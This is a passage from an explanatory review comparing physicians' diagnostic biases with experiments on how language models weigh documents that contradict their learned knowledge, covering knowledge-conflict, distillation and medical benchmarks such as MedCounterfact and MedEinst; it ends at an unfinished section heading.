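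The effect of information given before an examination is harder to interpret. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) lists a study in which only 23% of endoscopists gave the same diagnosis for two identical videos. The others changed their diagnosis mostly because of what they had learned beforehand. Some of those changes may have been correct if the video was ambiguous and the background information was relevant.

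### Estimates before and after a test

The experiments above recorded diagnoses, which cannot show whether an error came from a distorted prior or from misjudged evidence. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American primary-care practitioners, just over half of them residents. For each of several common situations, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research.

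The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, with the range supported by research in brackets. The fourth column applies the published likelihood ratio for a positive result to the practitioners' median estimate before the test.

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | What their own starting estimate implies | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 91% | 50% (10–19%) |
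| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 41–63% | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 18–23% | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 69% | 5% (0–0.11%) |

The practitioners overestimated the probability of every disease at every stage, but for different reasons. Their answers after a positive X-ray or mammogram are about what Bayes' rule would give someone who started from the same inflated estimate. For the exercise test, however, Morgan and colleagues calculated that the practitioners treated a positive result as if its likelihood ratio were 21, when research supports a value between 2 and 2.7. This overweighting corresponds to an evidence weight, w_e, of roughly 3 to 4 in the notation used earlier.

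A clear mammogram, by contrast, left the median estimate at 5%, which corresponds to a w_e of 0. The same group could thus give one result far too much weight and another none. However, these group medians may hide large differences between individuals.

The estimate before a test already includes the patient's age, symptoms and examination, so it is not a pure base rate. The woman in the pneumonia case had a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds. An estimate of 80% could mean that a practitioner overestimated how common pneumonia is or read too much into those signs. Many participants worked in academic hospitals, where serious disease is more common, and may have based their estimates on the patients they see there.

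Overestimating a prior differs from giving it too much weight. Morgan and colleagues included a purely numerical question in which one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%, and the correct answer is 2%. The test's likelihood ratio is 20, so a person who ignored the base rate entirely would answer about 95%. A person who simply repeated the test's 95% accuracy in healthy people would give the same answer.

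Treatment decisions can conceal these differences. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics, compared with 99.6% after a positive one. Most had lowered their estimate considerably but still considered a 50% chance of pneumonia high enough to treat, so the prescriptions alone would not have shown most of the change.

### The dispute over bias and knowledge

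Researchers disagree about what causes such errors, and therefore about how to prevent them. Croskerry (2002) catalogued 30 biases and shortcuts in emergency medicine and called the resulting errors highly preventable. On this view, the first step is to teach doctors to recognize these biases and shortcuts. Croskerry and Campbell argue that doctors fail to apply what they know far more often than they lack the knowledge.

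In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) reject that account. They argue that errors arise in slow, deliberate reasoning as well as in fast intuition, and that the cause is a lack of access to the appropriate knowledge. Norman was also one of Zwaan's co-authors, and the failure of experts to agree on biases supports his view, because it is hard to teach doctors to spot something that specialists in diagnostic error cannot identify consistently.

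The disagreement is partly about words. When a doctor knows a disease well but doesn't think of it, Croskerry and Campbell count this as bias because the doctor had the knowledge, while Norman and colleagues can count it as a failure to access that knowledge. Both descriptions fit the same case, so counting past errors can't settle which is right. Testing remedies is more useful because the two sides expect different ones to work.

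Courses on bias have a poor record so far. Two trials with medical students on emergency rotations and one with family-medicine residents found that lessons in recognizing biases did not improve diagnosis. Another experiment compared two checklists and found that a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy, while questions about the doctor's own thinking brought no significant benefit. However, Chua, Seth and Banerjee reported in *Debiasing anchoring bias in the context of telemedicine* that a combination of debiasing techniques reduced anchoring among 72 medical students.

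Structured reflection has worked better. Mamede and colleagues ask doctors to write down which findings support their first diagnosis and which contradict it, then list alternatives and examine each in the same way. When the residents in the 2010 experiment did this for the look-alike cases, the second-year group's average score rose from 1.55 to 2.03 and the first-year group's from 2.03 to 2.31. But the residents always reflected after a first attempt at the case, so some of the gain may have come from seeing it again.

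The 2012 analysis avoided that problem by comparing different cases. Its 34 residents diagnosed four cases quickly and four with reflection. Five experienced internists, who did not know which method had produced each diagnosis, classified the answers. Reflection raised correct diagnoses from 43% to 52% and cut errors attributable to distracting findings from 21% to 12%, while other errors hardly changed. Because the internists identified the distracting findings only afterwards, the analysis is weaker evidence about the cause than the 2014 experiment.

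Fifty medical students who followed the same procedure did not benefit. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the students did not know enough to recognize which findings distinguish one disease from another. The residents improved without any new facts about the patient, so they must already have had knowledge they had failed to use. These results support part of each side's case.

Directly teaching physicians which findings distinguish similar diseases also helps. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria had 91 Brazilian residents compare diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. Residents without the relevant training were later twice as likely to give a recently seen diagnosis to a similar but different case. In a separate experiment with 62 Dutch residents, those who knew the distinguishing findings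 best were also less influenced by a recent example, and took no longer.

On this evidence, availability bias is real, but knowing the alternative diagnoses well protects against it. That favours Norman's remedy more than Croskerry's, at least for residents working on written cases. Croskerry and Campbell fairly object that written cases leave out the fatigue and interruptions of emergency departments. Reflection also takes time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial by Steven Pauker and John Wong, who asked how a doctor is supposed to know when a useful shortcut has become a harmful bias.

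### Stopping the search and misjudging what it found

For anyone designing a test, the most useful distinction is between two mistakes that case reviews often group together. In the earlier example of diseases A and B, suppose that only an examination can reveal the strong finding that makes B more probable. One doctor diagnoses A, the more common disease, without doing the examination. A was the better answer given what this doctor knew, and the mistake was settling on it without examining the patient.

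Another doctor searches thoroughly, doing the examination and noting the finding, but gives the finding half its proper weight and still diagnoses A. Giving the prior too much weight could have led to the same diagnosis.

Either mistake can occur alone, but a doctor who is already too sure of A will see little reason to examine the patient further. Stopping is reasonable when no available test could change the diagnosis or the treatment, because more searching would waste time and might harm the patient.

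A written case that supplies every finding is suited to detecting the second mistake. To detect the first, an evaluator has to let the doctor or model decide which questions to ask and when to stop.

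## Experiments with documents that contradict what a model has learned

A written case can reveal that a model gives a finding too little weight. Researchers have used simpler material to test whether a model uses the text it receives at all when that text contradicts its parametric knowledge, which they call a *knowledge conflict*. Most of the experiments use questions with short factual answers, because the answer then usually shows which source the model relied on.

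### How the design works

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the capital of Poland without giving it any document, and the model answers Warsaw. The evaluator then supplies a text in which the capital is London and repeats the question. The model may follow the document and answer London, keep its original answer, decline to answer, or name a third city. Lai and Huang (2026) count these four outcomes separately in *FutureBench* because a model that abandons its own answer does not necessarily adopt the document's.

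Without the initial question, the evaluator cannot tell whether a model set aside what it had learned or had never learned it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with false statements of this kind. When the prompt named the wrong author for a book, the smaller models hardly ever gave the right one, which looks like careful use of the prompt. But without the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, all from older families, recalled 0% of the authors, so the prompt had contradicted nothing they knew. With capitals and official languages, models of at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more, so the false statements did contradict facts they had learned.

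Asking the model the question first also shows which answer to look for, since the model's own answer may be wrong. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), five models answered between 40% and 62% of 450 questions correctly from memory. An evaluator who looked only for the true answer would miss a model that kept its own false answer.

A single answer is still a crude measure of what a model knows, because it could be a lucky guess. Lai and Huang, who sorted questions into known and unknown by a single response, acknowledge this limitation. The probability that the model assigns to its answer is more informative, because it indicates the strength of the prior that the document contradicts.

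### Early experiments

The design goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), and *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) repeats it. The procedure starts with questions whose answer is a name, then replaces that name with a random other one in the passage that contains the answer. A model that relies on the passage should answer with the new name. But the rest of the passage still fits the old one. For example, a text that credits a famous novel to the wrong person may go on to describe the real author's life, so a reader could reasonably suspect a mistake.

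*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used coherent passages supporting the false answer, and models accepted them readily. Jeripity Venkata reports that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in the 2021 study and followed the document about 96% of the time in the 2023 study, and attributes the difference to the later passages being more coherent. The two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence directly.

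Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or word fragments) that elaborated the same claim. All 31 models then followed the false claim more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. But persuasion may not explain all of that increase. When the researchers instead kept the false sentence and put a paragraph about plant cells between it and the question, one Pythia model went from following the sentence 29% of the time to 93%. Some newer models followed it less often, by as much as 39 points.

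*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) trained models to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. The answer from memory changed with the passage, although it should have stayed the same. Removing the document is therefore a more reliable way to find out what a model would answer without it than asking the model.

Later tests added documents that call for a different response. FaithEval has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts, according to *aiXamine* (2025). In some, the context lacks the answer, and the model should answer "unknown". In others, the documents contradict one another, and the model should report the conflict. In the rest, the context contradicts common knowledge, and the model should follow the context. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often reverted to common knowledge in this last group. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gives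 a model the same question with and without the key information. A correct answer without that information suggests that the model relied on memory.

A model can take its answer from a document without reading the document well. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a 2022 study in which Hung-Ting Chen, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi gave models several passages and altered some so that they no longer supported the answer. The models largely ignored the change in meaning and still gave the name that appeared in the passages.

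### When memory prevails and when the document does

Across the 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tended to keep the answer they had memorized, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. Seventeen of the models also relied on memory more for countries that people write about often, although this effect disappeared in the largest model. The wording of the question could matter more than either factor. Changing a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted one model's reliance on memory by 95 points, according to the body of the paper, though the abstract gives a maximum of 80. A figure for how much a model relies on memory is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used to measure it.

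Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had put models in three situations. In the simplest, the model sees only the contradicting document and the question. In the second, it has already given an answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use. The table shows how often five models followed the same kind of false sentence in each situation. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions, with a prompt that instructed the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

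| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. The figures in the last column are approximate, because a separate breakdown in the paper implies lower rates for some models, such as about 63% for DeepSeek V3.

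The strength of the prior mattered mainly after the model had stated its answer. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence for 95% of the least-known subjects and 72% of the best-known ones. When given only the document, it almost always followed the sentence, however well known the subject. The model's prior weight, w_p, seems to have risen once its answer was part of the conversation. This resembles anchoring in physicians, and it suggests that asking a model for a working diagnosis before showing it the test results could make it less likely to revise that diagnosis. But the prompt in this condition also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more cautious.

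Instructions about how to use a passage can have unintended effects. Lai and Huang wrote true, false and uninformative passages for 3,629 questions about news events. One prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge and give the answer they believed. A second prompt told them to check whether the passage was trustworthy and to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. For events before the models' training cutoffs, all five models tested adopted false answers more often with the second prompt. The rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for OpenAI's o4-mini. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

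To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Lai and Huang compared more versions of it on 902 questions about later events. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check made all five models adopt false answers more often. The rates were lower when the prompt also asked for a check, though the prompts differed in other wording too. On the earlier events, a prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt. A Gemini model wrote the passages and graded the answers. GPT-5.1's grades matched the Gemini model's on 92% of a sample, but no human settled the disagreements.

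Whether keeping an answer is a mistake therefore depends partly on the prompt's instructions. If the prompt calls for the model's own best answer, rejecting a false passage is correct. An evaluator measuring persistence should state which source takes priority and keep that instruction the same throughout the test.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that conflicts are rare in text that real search systems retrieve, and that tests with artificial conflicts exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given. Her group also found that false text changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that vary over time or are disputed. Ideally, models would resist false text more on stable facts, which deserve stronger priors.

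### Trial reports about bowling balls and poisons

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, applied the design to medicine with a dataset called MedCounterfact. They took 203 clinical questions from systematic reviews, which are expert summaries of all the trials on a treatment. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with the treatment than with a comparison, and comes with an average of about two trial reports. The researchers then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with a nonsense word such as "blirbex", an unrelated drug such as penicillin, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin.

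Nine models answered the questions with and without the reports, and could always choose "Uncertain". They chose it more often for the altered treatments without the reports than with them. With the reports, they answered much the same way for the altered treatments as for the original ones. Prompting the models to act as experienced clinicians made no difference. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the share of "Uncertain" answers was on average less than 0.13 higher for the altered treatments than for the original ones in every model. Larger models and those with extra reasoning or medical training were not noticeably more sensitive to the replacements.

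Mo and colleagues measured adherence as the share of answers that matched the experts' answer to the original question. A high rate is desirable for nonsense words such as blirbex, because the reports are the model's only evidence about them and contradict nothing it has learned. For poisons and household objects, a high rate means that the model accepted reports that a doctor would have doubted.

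Suppose the odds that a certain poison helps patients are 1 to 100,000, and that favourable trial reports are 1,000 times as probable if it does than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the reports are still 100 to 1 against the poison. Fraud, a copying error or a deliberate test would be a better explanation of the reports. A model that concludes the poison works has given the reports too much weight or its own knowledge too little.

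The models' answers can be defended, however, because the question template begins "Given these studies", and someone asked to summarize a report can do so correctly without believing it. Mo and colleagues object to confident summaries without a warning, but they do not claim that a model should always reject such evidence. Whether the models mentioned the problem in their reasoning is a separate question from which answer they chose.

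The adherence rate also includes agreement that a model can reach without reading the document. "No difference" was the right answer to 46.3% of the original questions, so a model that always chose it would have an adherence rate of 46.3%.

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In one, another model flagged implausible evidence. In the other, the model answered from its own knowledge before it saw the reports. Both raised uncertainty only slightly. The models mostly erred by accepting whatever the documents stated, rather than by relying too heavily on what they had learned.

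### Better answers with less use of the evidence

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, found that training can push a model the other way. They studied *distillation*, in which a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In their version, the student writes its own answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, which answered questions about scientific papers.

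For each test question, Xu and colleagues found the passage that determined the answer and changed one fact in it. They might change a gain of 4.2 points to 2.4, or reverse which of two methods performed better. They then updated everything else that depended on that fact and left the question and the rest of the paper alone. Automatic checks and a manual review confirmed that the edited paper supported only the new answer. They instructed the student to use only the paper, so keeping the old answer was clearly a mistake.

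Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the edited ones from 44.5% to 39.2%, so an evaluation using only the original papers would have shown an improvement. When the student had answered a question correctly with the original paper, it repeated that answer for the edited paper 20.1% of the time before distillation and 35.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues call this *evidence bypass*; it is the error called persistence in the diagnostic tests.

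The two persistence rates are calculated on different sets of questions, because the distilled student answered more of the original questions correctly. This difference does not explain the rise, since persistence also rose as a share of all questions, from about 10% (0.490 × 0.201) to about 19% (0.524 × 0.358).

Distillation did not make the student worse at handling edited text in general. When Xu and colleagues reworded the decisive passage without changing its meaning, accuracy rose from 48.7% before distillation to 51.9% afterwards, a gain almost as large as on the originals. When they removed the passage, the student should have said that the evidence was insufficient, but the share of cases in which it did so fell from 22.0% to 14.4%.

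The effect was largest where the student had most strongly preferred the original answer before distillation. Xu and colleagues measured this preference without any document and divided the questions into four groups by its strength. Persistence rose from 12% to 17% in the group with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the group with the strongest. This is what we would expect if distillation made the student rely more on its prior, but the groups may differ in other ways, and the researchers do not claim to have identified the internal cause. On a second set of papers, accuracy again rose on the originals, by 2.1 points, and fell on the edited versions, by 2.6 points.

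### Why one document per question is not enough

Ordinary training data does not reward a model for using the document it is given. If each question comes with a single document, the model can find the answer in the document, or it can associate the answer with the question and ignore the document. Both strategies give the same answer to every training example, so they receive the same score. Xu and colleagues prove that for any model that uses the documents correctly, another that uses only the questions behaves identically on the training set, so adding more examples of the same kind does not help.

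In the log-odds form of Bayes' rule, let a student's log odds for the original answer be u + v when it reads the original document and u − v when it reads the edited one, where u is its prior preference and v is the document's contribution. Training on the original document determines only the sum of u and v. A student with u = 3 and v = 1 and another with u = 1 and v = 3 both have log odds of 4 on the original document and give the right answer 98% of the time. On the edited document, the first has log odds of 2 and keeps the old answer 88% of the time, while the second has log odds of −2 and keeps it 12% of the time.

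Pairing each question with two documents that support different answers removes the ambiguity. A student that ignores the documents must give the same answer in both cases, so it can be right in at most one. If it splits its probability between the two answers, the best it can do is give each a probability of one half.

Xu and colleagues trained a student on such pairs. It learned to imitate the teacher and was also penalized unless it favored the supported answer by a set margin under each document. They trained a second student on both documents without the penalty, and a third on ordinary documents with a teacher that was shown exactly which passage was decisive.

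| Training | Accuracy on original papers | Accuracy on edited papers | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Both documents, no penalty | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Both documents with penalty | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Teacher sees the decisive passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

Paired training with the penalty recovered 66% of the accuracy that standard distillation had lost on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on the originals. Across two sets of papers and two student sizes, it recovered 54% to 66% of the loss. Persistence still remained above the 20.1% measured before distillation. Where the student's preference had been strongest, persistence was 35%, compared with 29% originally.

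Without the penalty, the student repeated the old answer less often than after standard distillation, but it was also right about the edited papers slightly less often. Other errors had replaced some of the old answers. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy on the altered documents as well as how often the model repeats the old answer.

Showing the teacher the decisive passage gave the best results on every measure, which suggests that much of the problem lay in what the teacher conveyed. This method requires someone to mark the passage in every training document, whereas paired training requires someone to write and check an edited version of each document.

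### From stated answers to clinical findings

In most of these experiments, the document states the answer and the model only has to find it. A patient's record, however, may contain a new finding without naming the disease it points to, so the model has to know what the finding means, judge how strongly it favours one disease over another and combine it with the rest of the case. *CRiT-QA* (2026) notes that many earlier tests edit a single fact. It instead keeps the question and replaces every step of a longer chain of reasoning. This is closer to diagnosis, but the document still states the fact needed at each step.

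In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) compared how well models answer questions when a text states the answer and when they must infer it. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones of the same kind. All nine models became less accurate. On questions that required inference other than arithmetic or reasoning about dates, accuracy fell by 7.4 to 15.7 points. In eight of the models, it fell more on these questions than on those whose answer the text stated. Familiarity with the subject seems to help most when a model has to infer the answer, so a test limited to stated facts may underestimate how much the model relies on that familiarity.

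Yet the models rarely answered from memorized facts. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions about the invented texts matched the answer for the real subject. This rate may be low because Tighidet and colleagues also changed the names in the questions, which left little to prompt the old answer, rather than because the models had to reason. Persistence was common in MedEinst, where the altered cases keep almost everything that suggested the original diagnosis.

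Xu and colleagues could update every mention that depended on the edited fact, so the rest of the paper no longer supported the original answer. Doing the same for a patient would mean writing a different case. For the young man with chest pain, some of the unchanged details still favour pneumothorax, and the model has to weigh his previous blood clot against them.

A clinical finding is also weaker evidence than a plain statement that the prompt tells the model to accept. The model doesn't have to judge how much such a statement should count, so a document test can show whether the model's evidence weight, w_e, is close to zero but not whether it is the right size. A model that copies a conclusion from a trial report about a bowling ball may still overlook the significance of an old blood clot. Success with documents is therefore weak evidence that a model will use clinical findings properly.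 Failure is more informative, because a model that misses a stated answer is unlikely to do better when it has to infer one.

The initial question, which the model answers without the document, can be adapted to diagnosis. The evaluator can give the model only the patient's age, sex and main complaint and record the probability it assigns to each candidate disease. These probabilities are the model's prior for that patient, and the evaluator can compare them with the model's answers after it receives the findings.

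## Experiments that change the decisive findings in a written case

To test whether a model uses clinical findings properly, researchers change a decisive finding in a written case and ask for the diagnosis again. Several of them call the error they look for the *Einstellung effect*, after a German word for a mental set. Familiar features of a problem bring a familiar method to mind, which keeps a person from finding a better one. In experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people measured out water with three jars. After several problems that required the same long series of pourings, many kept using that series on problems with a much shorter solution.

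### Questions with a familiar trap

Kim and colleagues applied the idea to medicine in mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. In one, a patient who has no brain takes an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting, and has become less alert. Taking an anticoagulant and becoming less alert usually suggest bleeding in the brain, and one of the options is a CT scan of the head. Such bleeding is impossible in this patient, so the intended answer is to obtain more information. In other questions, a laboratory value is near the usual threshold for treatment, but the case includes a reason why the threshold does not apply.

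To avoid testing obscure knowledge, Kim and colleagues included a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five physicians who took the test averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%.

Newer models have closed that gap. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, and Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians. GPT-5.1 also avoided o1's mistake about measuring blood pressure on the forehead. Of the 20 questions that most physicians missed, the five best models consistently answered 55% to 70% correctly.

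Greater flexibility may not account for all of this improvement. The questions are public, so they may have been in later models' training data. In 53 of the questions, one option is to ask for more information, and a model that had only become more cautious would do better wherever that option is correct. The human average is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 55% to 75%, because only five physicians were tested.

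The missing brain makes the right answer certain, so the question doesn't test how a model would weigh a moderate finding. Each question also has only one version, so a model's answer can't be compared with its answer to the same case without the decisive detail. A model that orders the scan may have overlooked the missing brain or misunderstood the question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their questions measure the Einstellung effect.

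### How MedEinst builds its pairs

MedEinst, the source of the earlier chest pain example with the young man, pairs every case with a twin. Chen and colleagues built it from DDXPlus, a public collection of about 1.3 million computer-generated patients. Each record lists the patient's symptoms, medical history, actual disease and other possible diagnoses. From 226,814 records covering 49 diseases, they kept only those in which the actual disease and the leading alternative were nearly tied. A language model then turned each record into a first-person account.

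Three further prompts produced the edited case. One gave a model the typical features of both diseases and asked for the most critical phrase in the account that fitted the original disease but not its competitor. Another asked for a feature of the competitor that was similar in gravity and role. The last had the model rewrite only the sentence that contained the original phrase. For the young man, the result was this pair:

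| | Original case | Edited case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Man aged 22, smoker | Same |
| Symptoms | Sudden knife-like chest pain, worse on breathing in; breathlessness, fast heartbeat, low oxygen | Same |
| Family history | Pneumothorax | Same |
| Recent travel abroad | None | Same |
| His own history | Spontaneous pneumothorax | Deep vein thrombosis |
| Intended diagnosis | Pneumothorax | Pulmonary embolism |

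Chen and colleagues had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every edited case, and kept a pair if at least two of the three accepted the new diagnosis. Four experienced physicians then reviewed 1,500 of the 5,383 pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether both cases were plausible, the diagnoses appropriate and the edit minimal. They approved 96.1% of the pairs. Their agreement (kappa 0.79) was far better than that of Zwaan's physicians when they looked for biases. If the other 3,883 pairs are faulty at the same rate, about 150 of them are bad, too few to affect the results much.

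These checks leave open whether the new diagnosis is the most likely one. The prompt for the judging models named the new diagnosis and asked whether the case made it plausible and likely. Pulmonary embolism can be both for this patient even if pneumothorax is more likely. The physicians also rated diagnoses they had been given. Having them diagnose the edited cases without knowing the intended answer would have been a stricter check.

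### Three scores and what they count

MedEinst reports three figures for each model. *Baseline accuracy* is the share of original cases that the model diagnoses correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all pairs in which it diagnoses both cases correctly. The *bias trap rate* covers only the pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly, and is the share of these in which it gives the altered case the same diagnosis.

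GPT-5 diagnosed about 2,923 of the original cases correctly, a baseline accuracy of 54.3%. After the edit, it kept the old diagnosis in about 1,516 of those cases (51.9%), switched to the intended one in 849 (29.1%), and gave a different answer in about 558 (19.1%). Its robust accuracy, the share of all pairs in which it got both cases right, was 15.8%.

The low baseline accuracy of 54% is understandable because the cases were selected to be near ties between diagnoses. If two diagnoses are equally probable, even a perfect diagnostician will choose the actual disease only about half the time. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of skill. It may only reflect an existing bias towards that disease, which would also make the model likely to keep its answer after the edit.

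### Why a model might keep the old diagnosis

When a model keeps its original diagnosis, Chen and colleagues attribute this to strong statistical priors that override the evidence about the patient. But the unchanged details of the young man's case still favour pneumothorax, so a model could also keep that diagnosis after weighing all the evidence, including the old clot.

Whether that would be a mistake depends on the odds before the edit. Suppose a past pneumothorax is five times as probable in patients with a new pneumothorax as in patients with an embolism, and a past deep vein thrombosis is four times as probable in patients with an embolism. Replacing the first with the second shifts the odds toward embolism by a factor of 20. If the original case was a tie, as the DDXPlus probabilities imply, the odds are now 20 to 1 for embolism, and keeping the old diagnosis is wrong. However, a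 doctor might not consider the original case a tie, because both the patient and a relative had already had a pneumothorax. If the odds started at 40 to 1 for pneumothorax, the same edit leaves them at 2 to 1 for pneumothorax, and the model is right to keep its answer.

A third version of the case, with neither condition in the man's own history, would help separate these possibilities. If a model gives pneumothorax a 90% chance both in that version and in the one that mentions the clot, the clot has not affected its estimate. If the estimate falls from 90% to 60%, the clot has affected it, but the other findings or the prior still outweigh the clot. MedEinst records only the diagnosis the model names, so it would count both models as trapped.

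Persistence caused by base rates should be stronger for common diagnoses than for rare ones, but the results by disease don't clearly show this. Chen and colleagues report high bias trap rates in almost all models for both pneumonia, which is common, and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), which is much less common. A close resemblance to the textbook picture could cause persistence in both.

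### Are stronger models more susceptible?

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on their own, and the models' bias trap rates ranged from 37% to 66%. The table shows six of these models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Originals right | Kept old diagnosis | Switched correctly | Answered something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
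| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues' table gives little support to their argument that better models develop stronger priors, which blind them to contrary evidence. They base the argument on GPT-5 and Gemini, which combined the highest baseline accuracy with high bias trap rates. But GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B switched to the correct new diagnosis equally often. GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis more often only because the other two gave other wrong answers more often. Lingshu-7B had the lowest bias trap rate but was also worse than those three at finding the new diagnosis.

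Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Within the Qwen3 family, the bias trap rate fell from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at both 32 billion and 235 billion. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between size and robustness across all the models.

Each model's rate is also based on a different set of cases, because a model is scored only on the originals it got right. GPT-5's rate covers about 2,900 pairs and Lingshu-7B's about 800. This can badly distort comparisons. A model that answered "pneumonia" to everything would get all the original pneumonia cases right and no others, so its bias trap rate would be 100%. Comparing two models only on pairs whose originals both models got right would remove much of this problem.

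The three judging models were also among those tested. Since a pair needed two of their votes, the selection probably favoured edits whose meaning these models could recognize. That should have made the edited cases easier for them, so it is unlikely to explain the high bias trap rates of GPT-5 and Gemini. But it makes the judging models' scores harder to compare with those of the other models.

### Results on newer models

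The MedEinst models all date from 2025 or earlier. For 2026 models, the best comparison is MamaBench, in which three clinicians wrote both versions of each case, changing symptoms, severity, risk factors, timing or accompanying illnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 82.0% of the original cases right and missed 25.8% of the altered versions of those cases, almost the same share as GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 missed 40.0%, and GLM-5, which had the lowest accuracy on the originals, missed 50.4%. The stronger models did better on MamaBench. But since these rates include any wrong answer, a model with more medical knowledge would score better even if it were just as likely to repeat its original diagnosis after the case changed.

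Adewuyi and colleagues treat the gap between baseline and robust accuracy as a sign of fragile diagnoses, but their counts suggest a simpler explanation for at least one model. With their retrieval system, GPT-4o was about equally likely to miss a twin whether or not it had diagnosed the original correctly. It missed 60 of the 167 twins whose originals it got right (35.9%) and 18 of the 50 whose originals it got wrong (36.0%).

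Robust accuracy must be lower than baseline accuracy whenever a model makes mistakes on the twins. GPT-4o was right on 77.0% of the originals and 64.1% of the twins. If success on one were independent of success on the other, it would get both right in 49.3% of pairs, which is the rate observed. The gap alone is therefore not evidence that the model fixates on the first diagnosis, though fixation could still be present if general skill, which makes success on both cases more likely, cancelled out its effect.

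MedEinst is less open to this objection because it counts repetitions of the old diagnosis separately. With 49 diseases to choose from, an unrelated error would seldom produce that same diagnosis. Benchmarks that report only whether the second answer was wrong should publish the same breakdown.

### Asking the model to write the edit

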